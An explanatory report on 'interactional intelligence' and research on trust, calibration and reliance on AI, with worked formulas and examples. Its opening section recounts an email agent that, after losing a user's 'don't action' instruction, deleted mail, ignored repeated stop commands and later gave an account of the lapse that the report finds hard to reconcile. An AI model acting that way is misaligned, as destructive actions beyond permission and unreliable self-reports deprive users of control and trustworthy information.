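# Interactional intelligence: managing one's own thinking and feelings when working with AI

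## What interactional intelligence means and where the idea came from

Interactional intelligence is a proposed set of human skills for thinking and working in dialogue with AI systems and with other people. It covers judging when to trust an AI system's output, knowing how good one's own AI-assisted work is, handling feelings such as frustration and over-confidence, and deciding which parts of a task to hand over. Mihnea Moldoveanu, of the University of Toronto, and George Siemens, of the company Matter and Space, introduced the term in a paper dated 31 December 2024. They proposed a programme for redesigning higher education and reported no experiment. No known study tests interactional intelligence as a single ability, though much research is relevant to its parts.

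An incident from February 2026 included most of those parts. Summer Yue, director of safety and alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, was using OpenClaw, an open-source agent (an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks by itself). It ran on a Mac mini, and she wrote to it from her phone. For weeks it had handled a test inbox without trouble. She then gave it her real inbox and asked it to suggest what to archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to", according to her post, which Willison (2026) quotes on his weblog. By her account, the real inbox was so large that the software compacted the conversation, condensing the earlier part to save room, and lost her instruction. The agent began deleting emails. Between 6:00 and 6:03 pm, Yue asked what was going on, told it not to do that, told it to stop, and then wrote "STOP OPENCLAW". None of this worked, so she ran to the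 computer. Goldman (2026), in *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great*, writes that the agent deleted the entire inbox, while the agent itself reported afterwards that hundreds of emails were affected.

In posts that Landymore reproduces in *Meta’s Head of AI Safety Just Made a Mistake*, Yue explained that the agent had "gained" her "trust" and that she "got overconfident" after the weeks of success. Her trust was based on evidence, but from a smaller and easier task. She had sensibly kept the decision to delete for herself, but this arrangement existed only as a sentence in a conversation, which the software could discard. Her alarm is plain in the four messages she sent in four minutes through a channel that did nothing. Bad software was partly to blame, since a stop command that worked from the phone would have saved much of the mail, however confident she was. When Yue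 later asked whether the agent remembered her instruction, it replied that it did and had violated it, which is hard to reconcile with her own explanation that the instruction had vanished. Landymore worries that a user might believe such a reply and the promise of better conduct that came with it.

Practitioners whom Goldman interviewed describe the same difficulty in ordinary office work. Breeanna Whitehead, who runs a consultancy on AI operations, sees people either over-trust agents and clean up afterwards, or check every output and wonder why they have more work than before. She advises "designing the handoff", which means deciding beforehand which tasks an agent does alone, which get a quick review and which stay with a person. Shyamal Anadkat, a former OpenAI engineer, points out that a system with 95% accuracy on single steps becomes chaotic over twenty. If errors are independent,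 all twenty steps go right only about 36% of the time (0.95²⁰). A user who spot-checks single steps will find few errors, although nearly two runs in three contain at least one.

### The basic terms

Metacognition means monitoring and controlling one's own thinking, such as noticing that one has not understood a page and deciding to reread it. The psychologist John Flavell popularised the concept in the late 1970s while studying how children become aware of their own thinking. *The Metacognitive Demands and Opportunities of Generative AI* (Tankelevitch, Scott and colleagues, 2023) applies it to AI systems that produce text, images or code on request. The paper compares the user to a manager, who has to know what she wants, turn it into tasks others can follow, judge the results, and decide whether to delegate at all.

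They identify four abilities, using writing an email as the example. Self-awareness (what am I trying to convey?) and well-adjusted confidence (how sure am I that I can get the tone and detail right?) are part of monitoring. Metacognitive flexibility and task decomposition are part of control. Metacognitive flexibility means changing one's approach when it doesn't fit the situation, as when a formal writer notices that new colleagues write conversationally. Task decomposition means deciding which points to make, and in what order, before starting.

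Confidence can go wrong in two separate ways. Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches actual accuracy, and discrimination is the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. Suppose someone checks ten AI-written summaries, seven of which are accurate, and says she is 70% sure of each. She is perfectly calibrated but shows no discrimination, because she can't use identical ratings to work out which three summaries to fix.

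Trust here means expecting a system to do a task well, while reliance means acting on its output, whatever one feels about it. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, separate the two because people also rely on systems to save time, reduce their workload or find out what a system can do. Software engineers illustrate the difference between trust and reliance. In *Exploring Dependence, Overreliance, and Addiction Related Behaviors* (2026), most participants said they were cautious about adopting the output of large language models (the systems behind chatbots) without review. Yet entry-level and mid-level engineers often turned to a model before documentation or a colleague, and senior engineers did so noticeably less. The study treats this habit as a sign of over-reliance. Under a stricter definition it is only reliance,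 because preferring to ask a model first does not show that its answers were wrong.

Experiments usually use the stricter definition, in which over-reliance is accepting wrong outputs and under-reliance is rejecting correct ones. Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, gave 199 people six factual questions and a chatbot that answered three correctly and three incorrectly. One question asked which non-primate animals were the first to show that they recognise themselves in a mirror. A participant who accepted "Asian elephants" over-relied, and one who rejected "bottlenose dolphins", the correct answer, under-relied. Both errors occurred even though everyone could look up the answers. Some participants checked every time, wrongly thinking the questions were too hard for the chatbot, and others never saw a need to check.

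A person who always agreed with this chatbot would get three answers right, and on those three would be indistinguishable from a careful person. Skill in relying on AI therefore shows only over a mix of good and bad outputs. It is even harder to see when outputs have no clear right answer. Ibrahim and colleagues note that a model's reply can be partly correct or a matter of opinion, and that people now ask for advice on relationships and careers. They also distinguish over-reliance from overdependence, a lasting habit of substituting the system's judgement for one's own, which can grow without any single bad decision.

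The vocabulary for feelings is less settled. D'Amico and Geraci (2023), in *Beyond emotional intelligence*, found that "meta-emotion" has been used to mean thoughts about emotions, awareness of one's own emotions and, in the work of the psychologist John Gottman, emotions about emotions. They define "meta-emotional intelligence" as knowledge of one's emotional abilities together with beliefs about emotion. *Measurement of metacognition of emotional dimensions* uses "metaemotion" only for a feeling about a feeling and calls a judgement about a feeling "metacognition of emotion"; *Exploring quantitative measures in metacognition of emotion* treats the two as the same thing. For example, irritation with a chatbot is an emotion, while embarrassment at having lost one's temper with a program is a meta-emotion in Gottman's sense. Noticing that irritation is making one send the same failed request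 for the fifth time is metacognition of emotion, which is the most useful of the three in practice.

People may also be poor judges of how well they do this. D'Amico and Geraci report on a test taken by 1,084 Italians aged 10 to 19. Scores on emotional tasks barely correlated with how participants described their own emotional skill (0.04, where 1 is a perfect match) or how they rated their performance just after the tasks (0.09). The scoring is open to doubt because an answer earns more credit the more often other people chose it. Even so, a questionnaire about managing one's feelings seems a weak substitute for watching someone do it.

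### The proposal

*Interactionalism* (Moldoveanu and Siemens, 2024) argues that a degree tells employers less than it did because students can get good-enough answers to standard assignments from AI. It traces the problem to an old assumption that a skill belongs to one person, who exercises it alone and proves it by giving one answer to one question. It argues that work stopped fitting this assumption some time ago. More than 80% of work, by its figure, happens in groups and teams, and the market value of social skills has grown faster than that of technical skills for at least two decades. Now that AI systems can hold a conversation, tasks that people used to do alone are becoming interactive too.

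They give four examples. Reading becomes questioning, as the reader asks an agent to summarise a text for a purpose, answer questions about it and compare it with other texts. In writing, the person prompts, outlines, edits and selects, while the agent drafts, raises objections and gives counter-examples. Analysis becomes a chain of queries in which each inference guides the next. Coding had already become a team activity through paired programming, in which two people write code together, and AI assistants now help at nearly every stage, from choosing an algorithm to finding bugs.

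The clearest example of the change is Moldoveanu and Siemens's account of summarising a report. The worker used to read the report, take notes and write down the main claims and the grounds for them. Now the worker prompts a model for a summary with a stated focus, questions it with an audience in mind, verifies the answers against people or databases, has an agent explain how the report differs from another, and checks the result by questioning people or machines again. Besides asserting and explaining, the worker now needs what Moldoveanu and Siemens call interrogative skills (querying, verifying, challenging) and responsive skills (answering informatively when challenged).

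They give no figures on how many people work this way, and they describe a careful user. Someone who pastes a report into a chatbot and copies out the summary is also reading "interactively", but may understand less than before. The four examples make better sense as a standard for doing these tasks well than as a description of how people in offices do them.

Metacognition is part of the idea because language models differ from older software. A conventional program takes commands in a fixed syntax and does the same thing each time. With a language model, users have to guess how it will respond to a wording, test the guess, trace any failure to some part of the prompt and try again, while keeping their goal in mind. Moldoveanu and Siemens divide this work into nine metacognitive tasks. The first two columns of the table follow their list, and the examples apply each task to building an agent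 that sorts email.

| Task | What the person does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Self-explicitation | States the objective and the constraints before starting | "Clear out newsletters, and never touch mail from the bank" |
| Task specification | Decides in advance how to frame and solve the problem | Chooses to sort by sender, with age as a second test |
| Task decomposition | Breaks the task into connected sub-tasks | List the messages, propose deletions, wait for approval, delete |
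| Sub-task energization | Gives each sub-task its share of effort and resists distraction | Finishes the deletion rules before polishing the agent's tone |
| Task performance evaluation | Judges the outcome and what it was worth | Counts the wanted messages among a hundred proposed deletions |
| Task switching | Moves between different tasks | Alternates between rewriting the instructions and reading what the agent does with them |
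| Partial credit assignment | Works out which component of the plan helped or failed | Traces a lost invoice to the rule about senders |
| Objective refinement | Changes the goal in the light of the outcome | Decides that archiving is enough and deletion unnecessary |
| Task specification refinement | Changes the procedure in the light of the outcome | Keeps the goal but limits each batch to twenty messages |

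Moldoveanu and Siemens define metacognitive activity as monitoring and controlling one's own mental states. The general examples in their list, such as specifying *one's* objective and suppressing *one's* impulses, fit this definition, but the applications to AI fit it less well. There, self-explicitation becomes specifying an agent's purpose, and performance evaluation becomes designing metrics for the agent's conversations with its users. Writing down what a machine should do is design work. It counts as metacognition only to the extent that the writer must first work out what he or she wants, though that is often a large part of the job.

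Two of the skills that matter most in a case like Yue's, deciding whether to delegate and judging how far to trust the result, are not among the nine. The authors mention only in passing the ability to estimate the relative strengths of people and AI agents and to monitor whether an output is valid and useful. Tankelevitch and colleagues have a shorter list but cover both skills, under confidence and under "automation strategy", their term for whether and how to bring AI into one's work. *Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (2026) adds that the demands may grow as agents run for longer. The user then has fewer chances to step in, so the first instruction and the final check matter more.

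The two groups also disagree about what to do with these demands, though less than Moldoveanu and Siemens suggest. They oppose work that aims to lower the metacognitive load on users, and name Tankelevitch and colleagues as the example. In their view, simpler tools would waste a chance to develop people, and the boundary between what machines do well and badly is too jagged and changeable for any one simple design. Tankelevitch and colleagues do propose easing the load through systems that explain themselves and adapt to the user, but they also propose improving users' metacognition, which they regard as teachable.

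### Whose feelings?

A second table, alongside the nine tasks, lists five meta-emotional and meta-relational skills, all of which concern the people who will use an agent that somebody else has designed. Suppose a clinic builds an agent to answer patients' questions. For the designer, the three meta-emotional skills are inferring what intentions a patient reads into the agent (such as wanting to get rid of her), inferring what emotional state its replies produce in her, and measuring how connected and attuned to it she feels, using test characters such as a frightened patient and an impatient one. The fourth skill, which is meta-relational, is designing for what the patient thinks and for what she supposes the agent "thinks" she thinks, with the stated aim of greater intimacy. The fifth is fitting the agent's language to the style of persuasion that suits a given social setting.

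A year later, the phrase had a different meaning. Qadir and Khan, two engineers at Qatar University who drew on the proposal for a classroom study, summarise it in *From Individual Prompts to Collective Intelligence* (2026). In their summary, interactional intelligence combines metacognitive capacities with meta-emotional ones. The meta-emotional capacities are "managing frustration and over-confidence", trusting the system as much as it deserves, and staying engaged while AI does the routine part of the work. None of these is in the original table. The closest thing in Moldoveanu and Siemens is suppressing impulses for the sake of a purpose, which they class as metacognition. Qadir and Khan present their version as a summary and do not indicate that it differs from the original.

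"Meta-emotional capacity" now covers both a designer's insight into other people's feelings and a user's handling of his or her own, and the two can conflict. In the experiment by Yazan and colleagues, participants agreed with wrong answers more often when the chatbot was warm than when it was neutral. A designer who is good at reading users' feelings could thus make it harder for users to manage their own. From here on, this report uses the term in Qadir and Khan's sense of managing one's own feelings while working with AI, because that applies to everyone who uses these systems, whereas few people design agents for others.

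### Rival lists, and whether the skills are new

*Educating the Agentic Engineer* (2026) groups the skills people need differently. Its proposed framework, ACCEL, has five "competency pillars" for software engineers who supervise agents. One pillar, orchestration and delegation, covers choosing agents for sub-tasks, ordering the work, managing hand-offs, and changing the allocation as evidence about each agent's performance comes in. Another, verification, includes spotting outputs that are plausible but wrong, designing tests that AI contributions must pass, and relying on AI only as much as its demonstrated performance justifies. The paper describes verification as the point where AI-assisted practice most often fails.

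The OECD and European Union's *Empowering Learners for the Age of AI* (2026) is a framework for schools on AI literacy, which means knowing how AI works and where it fails. PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Commission presents AI Literacy Framework with the OECD* lists its four domains as engaging with AI, creating with it, managing it and shaping it. Engaging with AI, which the framework treats as the foundation, includes evaluating outputs and deciding what role AI should have in daily life.

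The lists agree that people must judge outputs and decide what to hand over, but they classify some skills differently. ACCEL places matching one's reliance to a system's track record under testing and verification. Qadir and Khan place a closely related skill, calibrating trust, under emotion, while Tankelevitch and colleagues would treat much of it as well-adjusted confidence. Because careful authors can classify nearly the same skill in three ways, the line between metacognitive and meta-emotional skills is probably drawn for convenience, and a test that scored them separately would have to show that they are distinct.

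The overlap also suggests that these may be old skills under a new name. ACCEL says its delegation pillar "recasts classical project management and software architecture skills" for teams with non-human members. The manager in Tankelevitch and colleagues' comparison would recognise most of the nine tasks. Sixteen months before Moldoveanu and Siemens, researchers at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, had argued in Times Higher Education's *Collaborating with artificial intelligence* (2023) that metacognitive skills would be central to working with AI. They added that many educators already knew these skills well.

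Moldoveanu and Siemens raise a version of the objection themselves, asking whether cognition was always interactional, and largely accept that it was. They cite the psychologist Lev Vygotsky, who saw thinking as internalised conversation, and Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber, who hold that people reason in order to justify themselves to others and persuade them. On this view, some famous errors of reasoning look like sensible habits for winning an argument or catching a liar. But Moldoveanu and Siemens reply that interactional skills are still not properly measured. Tests of intelligence and technical skill, and the newer measures of personality, examine people in isolation. They say there is no good classification of interactional skills and no reliable way to gauge a learner's progress in them.

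The authors concede more in that reply than they seem to notice. In their abstract, they call interactional intelligence "a net new skill set", but in the reply the skills are ancient and only the classification and the tests would be new. They also answer the philosophical form of the objection but barely address the practical one. A hiring manager who thinks interactional intelligence is project management will not be persuaded by an appeal to Vygotsky. The authors offer only one sentence on this, saying that working with AI agents requires skills that overlap with those for working with people and extend beyond them.

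The CSIRO researchers give a better reason to think that something has changed. People judge each other with shortcuts, such as assuming that someone who did well on one task will probably do well on a similar one. That works well with colleagues but misleads with AI, which can be excellent at one task and poor at another. Yue did something close to this when she reasoned from a test inbox to a real one, as she might have with a new assistant. If the researchers are right, the new part is fairly small. On top of a general ability to monitor their own thinking, people need to unlearn some habits of judging others and learn where a particular kind of machine fails.

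Researchers disagree about whether such a general ability exists. Tankelevitch and colleagues report evidence both for metacognition that works across all subjects and for metacognition that is specific to one field of expertise. If metacognition is mostly specific to a field, a programmer who is good at catching errors in AI-written code may be no better than anyone else at catching them in AI-written legal advice, and "interactional intelligence" would refer to a collection of separate skills. To find out, researchers would have to measure how well people work with AI in several unrelated fields, then test whether the scores correlate after controlling for knowledge of each field, general intelligence and ordinary skill in working with people.

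## Theories of trust, confidence and reliance

Most theories of how people come to rely on machines began in research on industrial control rooms. In 1994, the human-factors researchers John Lee and Neville Moray published a simple account based on how people ran a simulated pasteurisation plant, where they could take over any of three automatic controllers by hand. In this account, operators weigh their trust in a controller against their confidence in their own manual control, and leave the controller on automatic when their trust is greater. Each operator also leans somewhat towards automatic or manual control, whatever the plant is doing.

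*Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation* (Lee, 1992) describes four experiments with a plant that had automatic controllers. After a fault, operators' trust changed gradually over several trials. A statistical model combining trust, self-confidence and personal leanings accounted for 61% to 87% of the variation in how much operators used the controllers.

In this theory, people rely on a machine when their trust in it exceeds their confidence in themselves, so a person can start relying on a machine without trusting it any more than before. Suppose a translator rates her trust in an AI system at 7 out of 10 and her confidence in her own legal German at 8, so she translates a contract herself. Late in the evening her self-confidence drops to 6, and she gives the next contract to the system, although her trust in it is still 7. Tankelevitch and colleagues cite a chess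 study consistent with this, in which players' confidence in themselves predicted their reliance on an AI adviser, but their confidence in the AI did not. Misjudging oneself can therefore do as much damage as misjudging the machine. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) describes one such error, an illusion of competence that leads people to turn down good advice.

### How trust is meant to guide reliance

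A decade later, Lee and See presented a fuller model in *Trust in automation*. They define trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the outcome is uncertain and the person stands to lose something. In their model, beliefs lead to trust, trust leads to an intention, and the intention leads to an action.

An accountant deciding whether to let an AI system sort her receipts would start the chain with three kinds of information: what the system does (it sorted last month's receipts correctly), how it works (it compares each receipt with past entries) and why somebody built it (to serve small domestic firms). Her beliefs about these things determine how much she trusts the system. Whether she intends to use it depends on that trust, her workload, the effort of switching it on, the risk she sees and her confidence in doing the job herself. Even if she firmly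 intends to use it, she may not have time to set it up. If she does use it, she updates her beliefs based on how she sees it perform.

Because so many other things influence reliance, trust alone should predict it only moderately, as *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) found. Scores on a questionnaire about trust and intended reliance explained about 18% of the variation in how often people followed an AI's advice. Lee's much higher figures don't conflict with this, because they come from a model that used data from the same operators over time and included their self-confidence and personal leanings. The two results suggest that asking people how much they trust AI is a poor way to predict what they will do with it.

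Lee and See describe three aspects of how well trust fits a machine. Calibration is the match between a person's trust and what the system can do. Resolution is how much trust changes when the system's capability changes. Someone who rates their trust in a translation tool at 75 out of 100 for French, where it is right 95% of the time, and 70 for Icelandic, where it is right half the time, has poor resolution. Specificity is how narrowly trust is directed. Trust has functional specificity when a person trusts particular functions rather than the whole system, and temporal specificity when it follows changes in the system or its circumstances from moment to moment. Summer Yue's trust in her email agent had low temporal specificity because it stayed the same when the inbox became far larger.

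The feedback in the model can push people to extremes. An operator who distrusts a system leaves it off, and so never sees it work well. This problem is worst with systems that carry out actions, because people can observe their performance only by relying on them. Two people whose trust differs slightly at first may therefore end up with one using the system for everything and the other for nothing. High trust can also cause problems. Operators in Lee's fourth experiment looked more often at the controllers they distrusted, which implies that a fault in a trusted controller could go unnoticed for longer. Lee and See give the example of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose navigation system malfunctioned. The crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground.

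A trusting disposition does not necessarily lead to misplaced trust. Lee and See cite an experiment in which people who scored high on a scale of complacency about automation detected 53% of its failures, while low scorers detected 19%. They tentatively suggest that trusting people may adjust their trust more readily to the situation. They also hold that trust forms partly through feeling, along with analysis and analogy. This role for feeling gives some support to Qadir and Khan, who list calibrating trust among the meta-emotional capacities, but it equally supports the view that the skill is both metacognitive and meta-emotional.

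### Measuring calibration and discrimination

Lee and See's terms describe trust in a system. To measure confidence in single answers, researchers need formulas. The simplest one for calibration gives the bias:

calibration bias = average confidence − proportion correct

A person who is 90% sure on average and right 70% of the time has a bias of +0.20, which indicates overconfidence. A negative bias indicates underconfidence.

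Bias can hide errors that cancel out. Suppose someone judges 100 AI answers, saying she is 90% sure of 50 and 50% sure of the other 50, and is right about 70% of each group. Her average confidence is 70%, so her bias is zero, yet she is 20 points out in every single judgement. Expected calibration error avoids the problem by grouping judgements by stated confidence and averaging the gaps without regard to sign:

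expected calibration error = Σ (nₘ / n) × |accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ|

Here nₘ is the number of judgements in group m, and n is the total. Her score is 0.5 × 0.20 + 0.5 × 0.20 = 0.20.

Discrimination needs a separate measure. A rough one subtracts average confidence when wrong from average confidence when right. For the woman in the example it is zero, because she was no more often right when she felt sure. The usual measure comes from signal detection theory, which describes how people pick out a signal from noise:

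d′ = z(share of right outputs accepted) − z(share of wrong outputs accepted)

The function z converts a proportion into a distance from the middle of the normal curve, measured in standard deviations. Someone who accepts right and wrong outputs equally often scores zero, whether they accept nearly all of them or nearly none. A related measure, meta-d′, applies the same logic to people's confidence in their own answers.

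Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, show how both qualities might develop with experience. They asked 200 people to judge whether an AI was right when the only useful clue was the confidence it displayed. Their model of what people do with that clue is

log-odds of the AI being right, as the person sees it = b + w × log-odds of the AI's stated confidence

where log-odds means the logarithm of the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong. The number b is baseline trust, and w is sensitivity to the AI's confidence. After each trial, the person compares the outcome with what he or she expected and adjusts both numbers in proportion to the surprise. On average, participants began by treating a stated 50% as about 65%. Within 50 trials they had largely learned to correct for an AI that was always too sure of itself or too modest, but when high confidence meant that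 the AI was probably wrong, 44% of them failed to learn the pattern. They received feedback within seconds of every judgement, which few people do at work.

### Two users who rely equally

Suppose an AI system judges 100 claims true or false and gets 80 right. Ana and Ben each accept 80 of its judgments and override 20. Since there are only two possible answers, every override either corrects an error or introduces one.

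| | Wrong outputs overridden (of 20) | Right outputs overridden (of 80) | Final number correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 12 | 8 | 80 + 12 − 8 = 84 |
| Ben | 4 | 16 | 80 + 4 − 16 = 68 |

Ana and Ben accept the AI's answers equally often, so anyone who inferred trust from acceptance rates would conclude that they trust it equally. But they differ in discrimination, the ability to tell wrong outputs from right ones. Ana overrides 60% of the wrong outputs and 10% of the right ones, a d′ of about 1.5. Ben overrides 20% of each, a d′ of zero, so he would have done as well by choosing at random which outputs to override, and better by accepting them all.

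Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, work out the general case. The share of outputs that a person accepts fixes only a range of possible results. For an AI that is 80% accurate and a person who accepts 80% of its outputs, the range runs from 60 correct, if every override spoils a right answer, to 100. For someone who can't tell right from wrong outputs, the expected result is

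A × P + (1 − A) × (1 − P)

where A is the share accepted and P is the AI's accuracy. This gives 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68, which is Ben's score. Complementarity, in which person and AI together beat the AI alone, is possible only if the person accepts more than 2P − 1 of the outputs. That is 60% here, and 90% for an AI that is right 95% of the time.

Better AI therefore leaves people less room to help, and habits that once improved results can start to make them worse. Suppose Ana moves to a system that gets 95 of 100 claims right, and she still overrides 60% of wrong outputs and 10% of right ones. She now corrects 3 errors and introduces 9.5, leaving 88.5 claims correct. She can tell right outputs from wrong ones as well as before, but overriding at these rates improves the results only when there are fewer than six right outputs for every wrong one, which means an accuracy below about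 86%. To remain useful, she has to demand stronger evidence before she overrides.

### Two rates of appropriate reliance

Ana's score does not reveal what she would have answered by herself. She may have accepted a right output because she recognised its quality, or because she already held the same view. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, deal with this by asking people to answer first, then see the AI's advice, then answer again. They leave out the cases in which person and AI agreed from the start, because no one can tell from those whom the person was relying on. Two rates remain:

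relative AI reliance = switches to right advice ÷ cases in which the person was wrong at first and the AI was right

relative self-reliance = refusals of wrong advice ÷ cases in which the person was right at first and the AI was wrong

If someone's first answer is wrong in 20 cases where the AI is right, and she switches to the AI's answer in 15 of them, her relative AI reliance is 0.75. If her first answer is right in 10 cases where the AI is wrong, and she keeps it in 6, her relative self-reliance is 0.60. Low relative AI reliance means she relies on the AI too little, and low relative self-reliance means she relies on it too much.

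The rate at which people accept right advice means little without the rate at which they reject wrong advice. A person who always gives in scores 1 and 0, a person who never does scores 0 and 1, and someone who gives in at random 30% of the time scores 0.30 and 0.70. In all three cases the rates add up to 1, so only a sum above 1 is a sign that people can tell right advice from wrong. In an experiment by Schemmer and colleagues, people tried to spot fake hotel reviews. Without explanations from the AI, participants switched to its answer in 30% of cases when the advice was right and 28% when it was wrong, which gives rates of 0.30 and 0.72. Schemmer and colleagues take the second rate, which measures self-reliance, to mean that participants could recognise wrong advice, but it was high because participants rarely switched, whether the advice was right or wrong. With explanations, they switched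 in 39% and 31% of cases, so the explanations may have helped a little.

Other experiments show why a single score misleads. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included examples raised relative AI reliance and lowered relative self-reliance, as one would expect if they just made the advice more persuasive. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports that explanations raised overall appropriate reliance by two to four percentage points, but participants overrode wrong advice no more often with explanations (38% of the time) than without them (40%).

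Schoeffer and colleagues point out two drawbacks of the method. People at work often see the AI's suggestion before they have formed a view, and those who commit to an answer first may cling to it. Schemmer and colleagues also adopt a strict definition of success, counting reliance as appropriate only if person and AI together outperform either one alone. They acknowledge that if an AI's errors follow no detectable pattern, the best policy is to follow whichever of the two is better on average. A person who does this only matches the better of the two, so their reliance does not count as appropriate. Schemmer and colleagues confine their definition to tasks where some errors are detectable.

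### When a check is worth making

Ana and Ben could only accept or override. People at work can usually also take time to check the output. Whether a check is worthwhile depends on four quantities: the chance that the output is wrong (p), the chance that the check would catch the error (q), the harm an uncaught error would do (C) and the time and effort the check takes (k).

Without a check, the expected loss is p × C. With a check, it is the cost of checking plus the loss from errors that the check misses, or k + p × (1 − q) × C. Checking is better when the second figure is smaller than the first, which simplifies to

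p × q × C > k

The next table applies the rule to a check that costs £2 of somebody's time.

| Output | Chance of error | Chance of catching it | Cost of error | Value of checking | Worth £2? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meeting summary, weaker model | 10% | 60% | £50 | £3.00 | Yes |
| Meeting summary, better model | 2% | 60% | £50 | £0.60 | No |
| The same, with errors harder to spot | 2% | 30% | £50 | £0.30 | No |
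| Contract clause, better model | 2% | 30% | £1,000 | £6.00 | Yes |

As models improve and errors become rare, checking outputs stops being worthwhile when mistakes would cost little. For example, an unchecked summary from the better model has an expected loss of £1, whereas a checked one from the weaker model costs £4 (£2 for the check and £2 for the errors it misses). Checking is still justified when mistakes are expensive, and the case for it may even strengthen if people give better models more important tasks.

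Whether a check is worthwhile depends as much on q, the chance of catching an error, as on the harm the error would do. If q is zero, the check is useless however high the stakes, because the reader will approve the output anyway. A lay person rereading an AI's advice on a drug interaction may be in this position without knowing it, and would do better to look the answer up or ask a pharmacist.

The rule also assumes that checking never spoils a good output. If a hasty reviewer has a one-in-ten chance of wrongly "correcting" a sound summary, and each such mistake costs £50, then checking the weaker model's work costs £2 plus 0.9 × 0.1 × £50, or £6.50. The benefit is still £3, so the reviewer should not check the summary.

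Discrimination, the ability to tell risky outputs from safe ones, makes checking cheaper. Suppose that 2 of 80 safe summaries (2.5%) and 8 of 20 risky ones (40%) contain errors. At the prices in the table's first row, checking all 100 costs £200 and saves £300, a net gain of £100. A user who can recognise the risky 20 checks only those, which costs £40 and saves £240, a net gain of £200.

The rule depends on p, which the user has to estimate, and this is hard when errors are rare. A system that errs once in 100 outputs still has a 37% chance of producing 100 clean ones in a row, and one that errs three times in 100 has about a 5% chance. Months of good results are therefore weak evidence of whether the true rate is one in 50 or one in 500. Someone who has stopped checking also won't notice if an update makes the system worse or if the work changes. An occasional random check is more useful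 than the formula suggests, because it gives information about later outputs as well as the one being checked.

### What generative AI demands of its users

To apply the rule, a user has to estimate four quantities. Two of them, the chance of catching an error and the effort of looking for one, depend largely on the user, so estimating them takes metacognition. Tankelevitch and colleagues describe the metacognitive demands of prompting, evaluating outputs and deciding whether to automate at all.

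Prompting begins with putting into words what usually stays unsaid. Someone who writes to a senior colleague adjusts the tone without thinking, but may have to tell an AI system who the reader is and what tone to take. Writers in one study found it much harder to give a system instructions than to let it continue their text, because they had to shift their attention from the story to the system. Users also have to diagnose failures. A poor answer may be due to a vague prompt, a wrong setting, a task that the system does badly, or chance, since the same prompt can produce different results. Each cause calls for a different response. In another study, non-experts drew firm conclusions from one or two attempts and kept to polite, conversational phrasing even after an interviewer had shown them that another approach worked better.

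When people evaluate AI outputs, they judge work rather than produce it, and several things interfere with their judgement. Long outputs take effort to check, and research on reasoning shows that people settle for less certainty as a problem takes longer. People also rate an answer as more correct when it appears sooner. A system that writes four fluent pages in seconds may therefore make readers overestimate both the text and their own ability to find fault with it. In terms of the checking rule, the effort raises k, while the fluency makes p look smaller and q look larger than they are. The system may also make errors that no human colleague would make, and for something like an email there is often no agreed standard to learn from.

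Deciding whether to automate a task resembles what programming researchers call the attention investment problem, in which a person compares the attention a program would save with the attention needed to write it. Self-confidence affects this decision, much as it did in the pasteurisation plant. Studies find that less confident people use reminders and other external aids more, even when their ability is the same. Deciding well also means revising the decision. One programmer quoted in the paper turned off automatic suggestions and requested them only for repetitive work or out of curiosity about what the system would propose.

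The framework organises the difficulties well, but little of its evidence comes from direct measurement. Tankelevitch and colleagues reinterpreted usability studies, most of which had not measured metacognition, and they say that research manipulating users' self-confidence with generative AI was missing. Some of the failures have a simpler explanation. A person who persists with a bad prompt may lack mental flexibility but, as they acknowledge, may just have had no feedback. They also cite a study that found no over-reliance among novices learning to program with AI. The material dates from 2023 and earlier, so the difficulties with phrasing prompts have probably eased as models improved, but the difficulty of judging long outputs is less likely to have gone away.

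### Lower the demands, or train people to meet them?

Tankelevitch and colleagues suggest lowering these demands by having a system show how each part of an output relates to the prompt, or highlight the lines of code where its uncertainty is highest. Moldoveanu and Siemens would rather train people, and they cite research in which students relied on AI without learning from it. Tankelevitch and colleagues also separate metacognitive demand from cognitive load, the total mental effort of a task, and this distinction reduces the conflict between the two approaches. Typing a prompt instead of speaking it adds effort without teaching anyone to think, so even people who favor training could accept removing that effort.

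Checking is worthwhile when the chance of error exceeds k ÷ (q × C), where k is the cost of a check, q is the chance that a check catches an error, and C is the cost of an uncaught error. Halving k lowers this threshold as much as doubling q, but the results differ. Suppose 10 of 100 summaries contain an error that would cost £50, and a user catches 30% of errors at £2 a check. Checking all 100 costs £200 and saves £150, a loss of £50. A better interface that halves the cost of a check turns this into a gain of £50. With training that doubles the catch rate instead, the gain is £100 and the user catches six errors rather than three.

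That comparison favours training only if training can double the catch rate, which is a lot to expect. An interface helps every user as soon as it is introduced. But highlighting the code that a system marks as uncertain helps only if that code is likely to contain errors, and a user who has never learned to look for errors can't tell whether it is. Designers can reasonably remove work that only delays people's judgement, such as hunting for the source of a claim. It is harder to remove the work of deciding what one wants and whether one is competent to judge the result, because the system doesn't have the information. For these tasks, Moldoveanu and Siemens have the stronger argument.

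### Is trust the wrong target?

Everything so far assumes that AI outputs are either right or wrong. In *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, Benk and Sokol (2026) object that many decisions can't be judged that way, and that researchers have applied the idea of calibrated trust far beyond the control rooms where it originated.

They imagine a hiker at a fork in the trail, in fog, with a storm approaching. An AI tool correctly identifies the left path as shorter and recommends it. The hiker follows it, finds no trees for shelter, slips on the wet ground and injures his head. His trust was well calibrated, since the tool was right about the distance, but that is almost no evidence of whether he decided well. He might have done better to wait, turn back or ask an experienced hiker.

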